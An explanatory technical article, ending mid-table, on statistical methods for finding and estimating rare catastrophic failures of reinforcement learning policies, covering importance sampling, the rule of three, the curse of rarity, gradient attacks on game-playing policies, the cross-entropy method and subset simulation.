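# Finding rare failures in reinforcement learning policies

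## Policies, episodes and the probability of failure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the program to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, which is now usually a neural network. Some policies succeed in almost every run but fail catastrophically in a very few. Testing for rare failures means finding those runs, or measuring how often they occur, before anyone relies on the policy.

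The running example is a simulated humanoid. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained policies to keep a body with 21 degrees of freedom standing for up to 1,000 time steps. The humanoid has fallen if its head drops below 0.7 metres. Training took a little under 300,000 runs, after which the median policy of the five they tested fell about once in 110,000 runs. A tester who watched 10,000 runs would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no falls. Humanoids are still a common test case. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses one that must stay upright for 300 steps.

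### States, actions and episodes

Such a task is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) explains with a spaceship that learns to land. The process has a set of states $S$ (the ship's position, angle and angular velocity, and whether its legs touch the ground) and a set of actions $A$ (fire the main engine, fire the left or right thruster, do nothing). A reward function $R$ scores each step. A transition function $T$ gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the ship got there.

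A policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The observation may leave out part of the state, such as a gust of wind that affects the ship but that no sensor measures.

An episode is one run of the policy in its environment. It begins from an initial condition and repeats a cycle of observation, action and transition until the task is complete, a failure occurs or time runs out. The initial condition is whatever the tester sets before the first step. For the humanoid, it is a standing pose. Uesato and colleagues also tested policies that drive a simulated racing car, where the initial condition was the shape of the track, encoded in 12 numbers. The track stays fixed for the whole episode, so "initial condition" covers more than the state at time zero.

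The operating distribution is the probability distribution over initial conditions and disturbances that users expect the policy to meet. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues built this distribution from about 60 million poses taken from runs of a separately trained policy. They left out every run that ended in a fall so that each test would be feasible, because a fall is a valid failure only if some other behaviour could have prevented it.

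A policy's failure rate depends partly on the choice of this distribution. The same policy would have a different failure rate if testers started it from a crouch. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial systems, writes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that a statistical guarantee holds only if the operating distribution is appropriate and the simulator reflects the real system well enough.

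### The tester's experiment

Uesato and colleagues reduce each episode to a single yes-or-no outcome. The tester picks an initial condition $x$. Everything random that follows, in the environment or in the policy itself, goes into one variable $Z$, which the tester neither controls nor observes. A function $c$ then gives the result: $c(x,Z)=1$ if the episode ends in catastrophic failure, and 0 otherwise. With $X$ as a random draw from the operating distribution, the failure probability is

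$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X,Z)].$$

The expected value of a variable that can only be 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1. So $p$ is the share of episodes that would end in failure in the long run under normal operation. For the humanoid, $p$ is about nine in a million.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability of failure from initial condition $x$. Then $p$ is the average of $f$ over the operating distribution, and very different policies can have the same average. One policy might have a small chance of falling from every pose, while another is safe from all but a handful of poses, where it nearly always falls.

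*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) defines a rare failure similarly. The probability of failure is negligible outside a small region of inputs. A random draw lands in that region with probability $\delta$, and a run there fails with probability $\varepsilon$, so $p = \delta\varepsilon$. Finding one failure by unguided sampling takes on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon)$ runs, or a million if $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both one in a thousand.

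### What a tester controls and sees

The line between $x$ and $Z$ depends on the tester's access to the simulator. Simulators commonly expose one function that resets the environment for a new episode and another that advances it by a step. Gross and colleagues' tool hooks into both. A tester sets initial conditions through the reset function, and the humanoid tests used only this kind of control.

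A tester can also interfere during an episode through the step function. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) applies a disturbing torque to an inverted pendulum at every step. In the paper's general setup, a disturbance can alter the observation, the policy's choice of action or the environment's response, and a distribution $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ describes how likely each disturbance $x_t$ is in state $s_t$ during real operation. The tester now controls much of what was in $Z$, but the search is far larger because the tester has to choose a whole sequence of disturbances.

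In games and traffic, the environment may contain another agent, which the tester can control. Gross and colleagues trained two policies to play Connect Four and then fixed the column of the first player's starting disc. The second player won from four of the seven columns and lost from the other three. A tester could also choose all of the opponent's moves. A hostile opponent has no natural frequency, so the failure probability $p$ is then meaningful only relative to a stated population of opponents.

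A tester with more control over the environment can force failures more easily, but those failures may be of little use. For example, a hard enough shove will knock over any humanoid robot. According to the Stanford thesis *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, it is almost always possible to force some failure in large, continuous environments, which is why its methods look for likely failures.

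Testers also differ in what they can observe about an episode. At a minimum, they get a binary failure signal, which records whether the episode failed. Often they can also compute a robustness score, a continuous measure of how close the episode came to failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the miss distance between two vehicles as a common choice. The humanoid's lowest head height would also work as a robustness score, although Uesato and colleagues used only whether it fell.

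A tester may have the full record of states, actions and rewards but no access to the policy's inner workings. *Learning from the Test* (2026) assumes this level of access, with proprietary agents and third-party services in mind. With white-box access, the tester also has the network's weights and can calculate which small change to an observation would most alter the action. Even when the weights are available, a large neural network counts as a black box under Corso and colleagues' definition, which covers any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly.

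### Four aims

People who test policies for rare failures may want any of four things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

- **Finding any failure.** The task, failure search, is to reach at least one failing episode at the lowest cost. Engineers who work on control systems call it falsification.
- **Finding the most likely failure.** Among all the ways to fail, the tester wants the one with the highest probability in operation.
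- **Sampling the range of failures.** Here the target is the operating distribution restricted to episodes that fail, so that each kind of failure appears as often as its real share.
- **Estimating $p$.** This is risk estimation, and it needs a stated accuracy. Uesato and colleagues ask, for example, that the estimate lie within a factor of three of the true $p$ with 95% probability.

A small invented example shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that a walking robot starts from one of three poses.

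| Starting pose | Share of episodes | Chance of a fall | Falls per million episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 99.899% | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning | 0.1% | 10% | 100 |
| Twisted | 0.001% | 90% | 9 |

The failure probability is 109 in a million. The quickest way to find a failure is to start every episode from the twisted pose, which produces a fall after 1.1 episodes on average. Uesato and colleagues state that, in general, a search needs the fewest episodes when it always starts from the initial condition with the highest chance of failure.

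That same plan does badly at everything else. The most likely failure is a fall from the leaning pose, which the searcher never tries. All the failures it finds are of a kind that makes up 8% of real failures, and its 90% failure rate does not directly estimate $p$. Random testing draws episodes from the operating distribution, so its failures occur in the right proportions and its failure rate is correct on average, but it takes about 9,000 episodes to produce the first fall.

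The contrast also holds beyond toy cases. Delecki and colleagues observe that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which concerns ordinary software, points out that a counterexample proves that failure is possible but doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable, which matters to anyone with a reliability target to meet. A single algorithm can still be designed for several aims. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) designed one to search for failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the probability of failure.

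### Importance sampling

A tester who wants $p$ but cannot afford to wait for failures can oversample the dangerous cases and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. The tester draws $n$ initial conditions from a proposal distribution $q$ in place of the operating distribution, whose density is $p_X$, and gives each result a weight:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c(x_i,Z_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_X(x)}{q(x)}.$$

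If the proposal makes a pose 500 times more common than it really is, each fall from that pose counts for one five-hundredth. Take the walking robot again, and let the tester run 1,000 episodes, half from the leaning pose and half from the twisted one. With falls at their average rates, the sum is:

- Leaning: 50 falls, each with weight 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, for a total of 0.1.
- Twisted: 450 falls, each with weight 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, for a total of 0.009.
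- Estimate: (0.1 + 0.009) / 1,000 = 0.000109.

Although half of the test episodes ended in a fall, the weighted estimate still recovers the true failure probability. A thousand episodes of random testing would have had a 90% chance of producing no falls.

The correction is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as the proposal gives some probability to every initial condition from which the policy can fail. In the example, the tester can leave out the upright pose because it never leads to a fall. If the tester had instead left out the leaning pose and started every episode from the twisted one, the estimate would have been 0.000009, which is twelve times too low, and the tester could not have detected the error from the results.

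Some proposals that meet this condition give much steadier estimates than others. Uesato and colleagues proved that the steadiest proposal draws each $x$ in proportion to $p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. For the robot, this puts 97% of the episodes on the leaning pose and 3% on the twisted one, nearly the reverse of what failure search requires. When the tester controls all the randomness, the ideal proposal is the distribution of failures itself. Sampling from that distribution requires already knowing where the failures are, so practical methods have to approximate it.

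The formula also applies when testers add disturbances during the episode. Delecki and colleagues show that the weight is then a product of one ratio per step, $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ divided by the proposal's probability for the same disturbance. Small deviations from 1 compound over many steps, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 steps gives a weight of about 21,000. A single episode with that weight can dominate the estimate.

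A simple safeguard for initial conditions is to mix the proposal with the operating distribution, as Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. A fixed share of the tests is then drawn from the operating distribution, as in ordinary random testing. If that share is 10%, no importance weight can exceed 10, and a dangerous pose that the tester overlooked still appears at least a tenth as often as it would in ordinary random testing.

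## Why random testing misses rare failures

Random testing is a natural first method because it doesn't require guessing where the failures are. The number of episodes it needs depends almost entirely on the failure probability $p$. When $p$ is around one in a thousand, a few thousand episodes are usually enough, and random testing has performed about as well as more elaborate methods in several recent comparisons. At the humanoid's failure rate of one in 110,000, finding a failure by random testing takes more episodes than training the policy did.

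### The chance of seeing no failure

An episode ends without failure with probability $1-p$. If the episodes are independent draws from the operating distribution, the chance that $n$ of them all end without failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The approximation is close when $p$ is small, and $np$ is the number of failures a tester should expect. For the median humanoid policy, the formula gives:

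| Episodes | Expected falls | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 220,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 300,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 330,000 | 3 | 5% |

A tester who runs as many episodes as training used still has about a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about $3/p$ episodes, or 330,000, where $p$ is the probability of a fall in each episode. In the simulator that Uesato and colleagues used, random testing took 77 hours on average to find the first fall, so 330,000 episodes would take nearly ten days.

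The appendix to their paper mistakenly states that even $2/p$ experiments leave a more than 50% chance of detecting no failures. The correct figure is about 13.5%, because by the appendix's own formula the chance of detecting no failures in $c/p$ experiments tends to $e^{-c}$, and $e^{-2}$ is about 0.135. The chance exceeds 50% only below about $0.69/p$ episodes, or 76,000 for the humanoid. The mistake does not affect the paper's experiments.

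### What a perfect record proves

In practice a tester does not know $p$ and has to reason backwards from the results. Suppose that $n$ episodes produced no failures. The tester can rule out any value of $p$ that would have made such a record less than 5% likely. The largest value left is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it holds with 95% confidence. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, applies the exact formula to robot trials. After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, and after 50 trials 5.8%. A commercial truck planner that had no failures in 2,000 runs could still fail once in about 670. For the humanoid, 10,000 episodes without a fall would leave room for a rate of one in 3,300, which is 33 times the real one.

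This ceiling depends only on the size of the test, so it is a poor estimate of the risk. For example, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drugs favours using the rule of three to estimate how often a side effect occurs when nobody had it in the trials but doctors or patients reported it after the drug went on sale. The resulting figure can be higher than the side effect's real frequency.

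For records that do contain failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives a similar upper limit on $p$. At 95% confidence, it is the value of $p$ at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. When failures are rare, the bound is about $4.7/n$ after one failure and $6.3/n$ after two. *CORE-RL* (2026) certifies a reinforcement learning policy only if this bound is no higher than a chosen threshold. If no failures occur, certification takes 59 episodes at a threshold of 5% and about 300,000 at a threshold of one in 100,000.

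A policy can meet the threshold and still be unlikely to pass the test. The humanoid policy's real failure rate is slightly below the threshold of one in 100,000, but the policy would complete 300,000 episodes without a fall only 6.5% of the time. To pass that test 95% of the time, a policy would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the threshold.

These calculations assume that episodes are independent. Episodes drawn at random in a simulator are, but *Physical AI* warns that trials on a real robot may be correlated because they share a setup or operator, or belong to one continuous run.

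### The error in the estimate

A tester who wants to know $p$ itself, and not just a ceiling on it, has to see a fair number of failures. Under random testing, the estimate of $p$ is the number of failures divided by $n$. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Reducing the error to 20% therefore requires enough episodes to expect 25 failures, which is $25/p$. For the humanoid, that is 2.75 million episodes. Halving the error to 10% requires four times as many, or 11 million.

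Uesato and colleagues ran 20 million random episodes to get reference values for the humanoid, and reported that two standard errors were within 20% of the estimate. The most reliable of their five policies fell about once in 180,000 episodes, and for that rate the formula gives two standard errors of 19%, which is consistent with their report.

Estimating $p$ to within a factor of three takes fewer episodes. In the experiments, random testing needed 510,000 episodes to do this with 95% probability. The median policy should fall 4.6 times on average in that many episodes. The estimate is outside the target range mainly when the tester sees one fall or none, which happens about 5.5% of the time.

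With so few failures, a longer test can be less reliable than a shorter one. In a test of just under 330,000 episodes, a single fall is enough to bring the estimated failure rate within a factor of three of the true rate, so the chance of missing that target is about 5%. At 340,000 episodes, a single fall gives an estimate slightly too low to meet the target, and the chance of missing it rises to about 19%. Uesato and colleagues saw the same unevenness in their plots and attributed it to the small number of failures.

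### When one failure outweighs millions of successes

Machine learning researchers usually justify testing on a random sample with a general guarantee about averages, such as Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that each episode has a loss between 0 and $a$. The true expected loss then exceeds the observed average by less than $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

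For a benchmark with losses between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 at 95% confidence takes only 150 episodes, but the number required grows with $a^2$. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides a single at-fault crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. If the benefit of one mile counts as 1, then $a$ is $10^8$, and the same guarantee requires $10^{16}$ times as many trips as it would if a crash counted as a loss of 1.

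Hoeffding's inequality overstates the number of episodes needed because it depends on the largest possible loss but not on how rarely that loss occurs. Even with $a = 1$, it requires 15 billion episodes without a failure to show that $p$ is below one in 100,000, whereas the rule of three requires 300,000. Sharper inequalities remove much of this excess, but the average still depends on whether the rare failure occurs during testing.

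Suppose the company's car crashes an average of twice in every 100 million miles. Driving then adds 1 per mile and crashes subtract an average of 2, so the car does harm overall, at a rate of −1 per mile. After 50 million test miles, there is a 37% chance that it has not crashed, in which case the observed average would be +1. One crash would bring the average to −1, and two to −3.

### Choosing between policies

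Comparing two policies is harder than testing one. *Physical AI* estimates that even with ordinary success rates of 60% and 70%, each policy needs about 356 trials for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the same kind of calculation, comparing a humanoid policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes with one that falls twice as often would take about 2.6 million episodes per policy.

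Uesato and colleagues tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid policies, saved at even intervals during training, excluding the early period of frequent falls. They ran 500,000 random test episodes, or about 10,000 per policy if spread evenly. Of the 50 policies, 36 never failed, so random testing gave no basis for choosing among them.

The 36 apparently perfect policies were not equally good. In a test of 160,000 episodes per policy, which took 231 days of processor time, only two of the 50 policies never fell, so at least 34 of the 36 fell at least once. A policy that falls once in 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 without a fall, so a perfect record of that length is weak evidence that a policy falls less often than that. When the researchers instead concentrated the tests on poses that a learned failure predictor rated as risky, they selected a policy more than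 three times as robust as the one they selected by random testing.

Taking the last policy from training would not have solved the problem, because reliability did not rise steadily during training, although average reward usually does, at least roughly. Uesato and colleagues attribute this difference to the learning algorithm meeting situations at random, as random testing does, and so seeing too few rare failures to learn to avoid them. Some of the unevenness they measured must be noise, however. A policy that falls once in 110,000 episodes would be expected to fall only about 1.5 times in a test of 160,000, which is too few to separate the best policies from one another.

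### The curse of rarity

A tester might instead train a second neural network to generate hard tests. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that rare events make this kind of learning difficult too. Their argument applies to any neural network that has to learn about rare events, including one that drives the surrounding traffic in a simulator and tries to make a self-driving car crash. It runs as follows:

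1. To improve a neural network, a learning algorithm needs the gradient, which shows how a small change to each of the network's parameters would affect its performance. The algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of samples.
2. Only a small share of samples, $\rho$, involve safety-critical events. The rest contribute nothing to the gradient on average.
3. Those other samples still add noise. Setting their contributions to zero would leave the expected gradient unchanged and could not increase the variance of the estimate.
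4. Suppose also that the average squared contribution is the same for critical and ordinary samples. The variance of the usual estimate is then at least $1/\rho$ times the variance of the estimate that counts only critical samples. If $\rho$ is one in a million, that is a factor of at least a million.
5. A learning algorithm therefore needs far more data as critical events get rarer. Making the car safer makes them rarer still, so each improvement is harder than the last.

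The second premise is reasonable for a network that controls traffic, because it can learn little about how to cause a crash when no other car is near the one being tested. Liu and Feng say that the average contribution need not be exactly zero, only much smaller than that of the critical samples. The variance grows in proportion to $1/\rho$. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth with rarity because they define rarity as the number of powers of ten in $1/\rho$.

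Premise 4 is the weakest. Liu and Feng defend it by arguing that networks start with random parameters, so at first the size of a sample's contribution has little to do with whether the sample is critical. They acknowledge that this is an approximation that fits best at the start of training.

The simplest test generator receives a reward of 1 if the policy under test fails and 0 otherwise. In basic policy-gradient learning, each episode's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its reward. An episode without a failure therefore contributes zero, so it adds no noise and the algorithm can leave it out without changing the result.

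The conclusion still holds in this case, for a different reason. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) contains a proof that does not need premise 4. The paper is about training language models, where the rare event is a correct answer, but the mathematics is the same when the rare event is a failure. Let $Z$ be one episode's contribution to the gradient in some chosen direction. Because $Z$ is zero unless the episode fails,

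$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{p}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z \mid \text{failure}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2 \mid \text{failure}]}} \le \sqrt{p}.$$

The left side is a signal-to-noise ratio, and the number of samples needed grows with the inverse of its square. The learning algorithm therefore needs on the order of $1/p$ episodes to determine whether a small step in that direction would make failures more or less likely. If a test generator for the humanoid starts by producing ordinary poses, it needs on the order of 110,000 episodes before its first reliable update. The proof covers only this early stage. Once the generator begins to produce failures more often, each update needs fewer episodes.

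Liu and Feng's first suggested remedy is to train mainly on critical events, which requires deciding which events are critical. In a preprint with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) explain that training a network to drive safely requires near misses as well as crashes, so that it can compare the two. Even a run that ends in a crash may include a long uneventful stretch that is useless for training. A binary failure signal is little help in identifying critical events, because it gives a near miss and an uneventful drive the same score.

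The other two suggestions are to build models that can reason about rare events from ordinary experience, as human learners do after fewer than 100 hours of driving, and to make critical events less common. Roadside sensors that cover a car's blind spots, for example, would make critical events less common and the roads safer, but random testing would take even longer to find the remaining failures.

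### Rarity and dimensionality

The name echoes the curse of dimensionality, a term the mathematician Richard Bellman coined for a different problem. As the number of variables grows, the space of possible situations grows so fast that any set of samples becomes sparse. A grid with spacing $\epsilon$ over $d$ variables needs about $(1/\epsilon)^d$ points. For the 12 numbers that describe a racing track, ten values per number would make a trillion tracks.

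Rare failures can be hard to find even when there are few variables. If a policy has one starting condition, a number between 0 and 1, and fails only within an interval one-millionth wide, random testing will need about a million episodes on average to find a failure. It would need just as many with a thousand variables and the same failure probability $p$, because the chance of finding no failure in $n$ episodes, $(1-p)^n$, doesn't depend on the number of variables. In the preprint, Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity and the curse of dimensionality completely different. The published version makes the distinction less clear by describing the curse of rarity as a combination of rare events and many variables, although its theorem depends only on how rare the events are.

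The rarity of failures and the large number of variables each make the other harder to deal with. Importance sampling can reduce the number of simulations needed to study rare events, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. According to the preprint, this is why most tests of self-driving cars that use importance sampling cover only short scenes with a few other road users. Deep learning works well with many variables, but it needs a gradient, and rare failures provide very little gradient.

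## Why gradient attacks and classical rare-event methods can stall

Without seeing any failures, a tester who has the policy's weights can calculate a gradient that shows how the policy's choice of action responds to a small change in its observation. Attacks that use this gradient are fast and damaging, but they reveal little about how often the policy fails in normal operation. Two older methods, the cross-entropy method and subset simulation, need no gradient and target rare failures directly. They approach failure in stages, so they need a score that separates near misses from uneventful episodes.

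### Gradient attacks on observations

An image classifier can make mistakes when someone changes each pixel by an amount too small to see. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried the same kind of attack on policies that play Atari video games. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), replaces the observation $x$ with

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

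Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the probabilities it gives to the possible actions. The loss $J$ is low when the network strongly favours the action it already prefers. Each number in the observation moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, which makes the preferred action less likely. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version that takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$. After each step, it pulls back any number that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value:

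$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big).$$

Huang and colleagues attacked policies trained on four games with three learning algorithms. In many cases, they cut the average game score by half or more by changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change too small to register in an ordinary 8-bit image.

These results show that the networks are sensitive, but not that the policies often fail, because normal operation would almost never produce the attacked observations. Each observation has four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and FGSM shifts all of them in the most harmful direction. If the network is roughly linear and every number matters equally, the attack changes the loss 168 times as much as random noise of the same size typically would. A policy can therefore fail badly under attack and still have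 a tiny failure probability $p$. Uesato and colleagues restricted their search to the operating distribution.

Gradient attacks also stay close to observations that the tester already has, whereas failure search covers every situation in the operating distribution. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) draws this contrast. If a humanoid falls only from twisted poses, attacking its observations as it stands upright will not reveal the problem.

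FGSM is also limited because its loss concerns a single action, whereas failure depends on the whole episode. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Pong. An attack made the policy miss the ball when the ball was near the paddle, but had no effect on the reward when it was far away. Lin and colleagues therefore attacked only when the policy strongly preferred one action over another. Across five games, this did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter of the attacks.

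Another attack was designed to lure the policy into a chosen state. A learned video model predicted where each sequence of actions would lead, and a search using the cross-entropy method picked the sequence that ended closest to the target. The attacker then altered the observations so that the policy took those actions. This worked more than 70% of the time. The attack used the gradient only to induce each action after the search had chosen it.

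FGSM also treats the policy's preferred action as correct, as Huang and colleagues state. In a rare failure, that action may be the mistake, so pushing the policy away from it could prevent the failure.

A tester could differentiate the outcome of the episode with respect to the initial condition, but this requires derivatives through every step of the simulator. Contacts make this difficult because a foot that lands slightly earlier can abruptly change the forces on the body. Some simulators provide no derivatives at all. Sinha and colleagues tested policies on a racing game whose rendering engine prevented them from computing derivatives, so they fitted a statistical model to the scores of tested tracks and used the model's gradient instead.

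A binary failure signal is worse still, because when the initial condition determines the outcome, the signal is flat almost everywhere and its derivative there is zero. Huang and colleagues had a similar problem with policies that pick the highest-valued action, and solved it by using smooth probabilities to calculate the attack. Replacing the yes-or-no outcome with a robustness score solves the same problem for a whole episode.

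Even good gradients do not directly give the failure probability $p$, because moving test cases towards failure changes how densely they fill the space. Sinha and colleagues point out that correcting for this change generally requires second derivatives. In their two-variable example, following the gradient squeezed all the samples onto two lines.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method moves a proposal distribution towards failure over several rounds. Let $s(x)$ be the robustness score, with lower values more dangerous. The steps are:

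1. Choose a family of distributions $q_\theta$, such as bell curves with an adjustable mean, and start at or near the operating distribution.
2. Draw $N$ initial conditions from the current proposal, run the episodes and score them.
3. Set a threshold $\gamma_k$ so that the most dangerous fraction $\rho$ of the scores lies below it. If this threshold is already past the point of failure, use the point of failure instead.
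4. Refit the proposal to the episodes below the threshold, giving each its importance weight $w(x_i)$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{s(x_i)\le\gamma_k\}\,\log q_\theta(x_i).$$

5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure, then draw a fresh batch and estimate $p$ by importance sampling.

In an invented example, a robot's starting lean follows a standard bell curve, and the robot falls if the lean exceeds 4.29 standard deviations. That happens about once in 110,000 episodes, as with the median humanoid. The score is the distance left before the lean reaches 4.29. The proposal is a bell curve with a fixed width, and $\rho$ is 10%. With large batches, the method would proceed as follows:

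| Round | Mean lean under the proposal | Where the worst 10% begins | Share of episodes that fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 0.0009% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60 | 17% |
| 4 | 4.50 | not needed | 58% |

Round 1 is random testing and will almost certainly produce no falls, but the episodes with the largest leans still show which way to move the search.

Now suppose the tester records only whether the robot fell. A first batch of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no falls, and a batch of 10,000 has about a 91% chance. If no episode contains a fall, they all have the same score, so there is no worst 10% to refit on. If the software breaks ties at random, the new proposal is the old one plus some noise, so the next round is more random testing.

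The adjustable threshold that Corso and colleagues describe for batches without failures works only if scores vary among safe episodes. A single fall does not help much either, because the best-fitting bell curve for one pose has no width, so the tester would keep drawing that pose.

The method has worked on driving policies when the score was continuous. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested two policies on a simulated highway with five other cars. The score was the minimum time-to-collision, meaning how close in time the car came to hitting something. The proposal covered the cars' starting positions and speeds, and 404 weights of the neural network driving the other cars. The learned proposal boxed in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20% faster. Dangerous events became 2 to 20 times as common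 as under random testing.

The gain is smaller once we count the episodes used to learn the proposal. For the first policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 episodes. O'Kelly and colleagues then used another 100,000 episodes to estimate the probability of an event that occurs about 12 times in a million, with a standard error of 8.9 in a million. Random testing with all 600,000 episodes would have given a standard error of about 4.5 in a million.

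The second policy drives from camera images. The researchers reused the settings they had tuned on the first policy and needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes. They used another 50,000 episodes for the estimate, which had a standard error of 18 in a million, compared with about 29 in a million for random testing with the same total of 70,000 episodes.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation also works in stages, but it keeps a population of test cases and does not fit a distribution to them. Multilevel splitting is a closely related method. Both rewrite a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let $F_0$ contain all episodes and $F_T$ only the failures, with each set in between containing the episodes that score below a stricter threshold than the last. Then

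$$p = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(F_t \mid F_{t-1}).$$

The thresholds should make each factor neither too small nor too large, as *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) explains. A very small factor is another rare event, while factors close to 1 require too many levels. The standard algorithm, set out in *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), sets the thresholds as it goes:

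1. Run $N$ random episodes and sort them by score.
2. Keep the worst 10%, and set the threshold at the score that separates them from the rest.
3. Generate a new batch by making small random changes to the survivors and running the altered episodes. Accept a change only if the new score is still below the threshold, using an acceptance rule that preserves the proportions of the operating distribution.
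4. Repeat from step 2 until at least 10% of a batch fails.
5. Multiply 0.1 for each completed level by the share of failures in the last batch.

Step 3 is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, meaning that it explores a distribution through a chain of small random moves. For a policy that fails once in 110,000 episodes, batches of 1,000 would ideally contain the following numbers of failures:

| Batch | Episodes sampled | Expected failures |
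|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 0.009 |
| 2 | Worst 10% | 0.09 |
| 3 | Worst 1% | 0.9 |
| 4 | Worst 0.1% | 9 |
| 5 | Worst 0.01% | 91 |
| 6 | Worst 0.001% | 909 |

The algorithm stops after the fifth or sixth batch, or roughly 5,000 to 6,000 episodes. The first failure usually appears in the third or fourth batch. If all samples were independent, the estimate of $p$ would have a relative error of about 21%. Random testing would need about 2.4 million episodes to match that.

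A binary failure signal defines no intermediate events between $F_0$ and failure. The product of conditional probabilities in subset simulation then has a single factor, $p$ itself, so the method becomes random testing.

The figure of 5,000 to 6,000 episodes assumes ideal mixing, in which each batch is as good as a set of independent draws from its level and each draw takes one episode. In practice, the samples in a batch resemble one another because they descend from the same survivors. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) identifies this dependence as a drawback of the method. Taking several moves per sample reduces the dependence, but every move requires another episode.

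Assuming ideal mixing also hides the need for an informative score. Suppose a tester gave each safe episode a random score and ranked all failures below the safe ones. The table would still be correct, but the tester would have no efficient way to sample the worst 0.1%. A small change to one of those episodes would produce an unrelated score, so finding each new one would take about 1,000 episodes. The method saves effort only when small changes to a dangerous episode usually produce another dangerous episode.

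Randomness that the tester cannot control causes the same difficulty. If a fall depends mainly on noise during the episode, rerunning the policy from a dangerous pose with fresh noise will usually produce a safe episode. The estimate remains valid, but the algorithm rejects most of its moves.

Sinha and colleagues compared multilevel splitting with random testing, giving each the same number of simulator calls (50,000 to 100,000). They also tested their own method, neural bridge sampling. It replaces hard thresholds with a smooth penalty, follows gradients of the score and trains a neural network to reshape the search space so that moves are easier. The table shows each method's relative mean squared error, except for the two racing policies, where it shows only the variance component of that error.

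| System | Failures per million | Random testing | Multilevel splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable function | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Rocket 1 | 23 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Rocket 2 | 240 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 |
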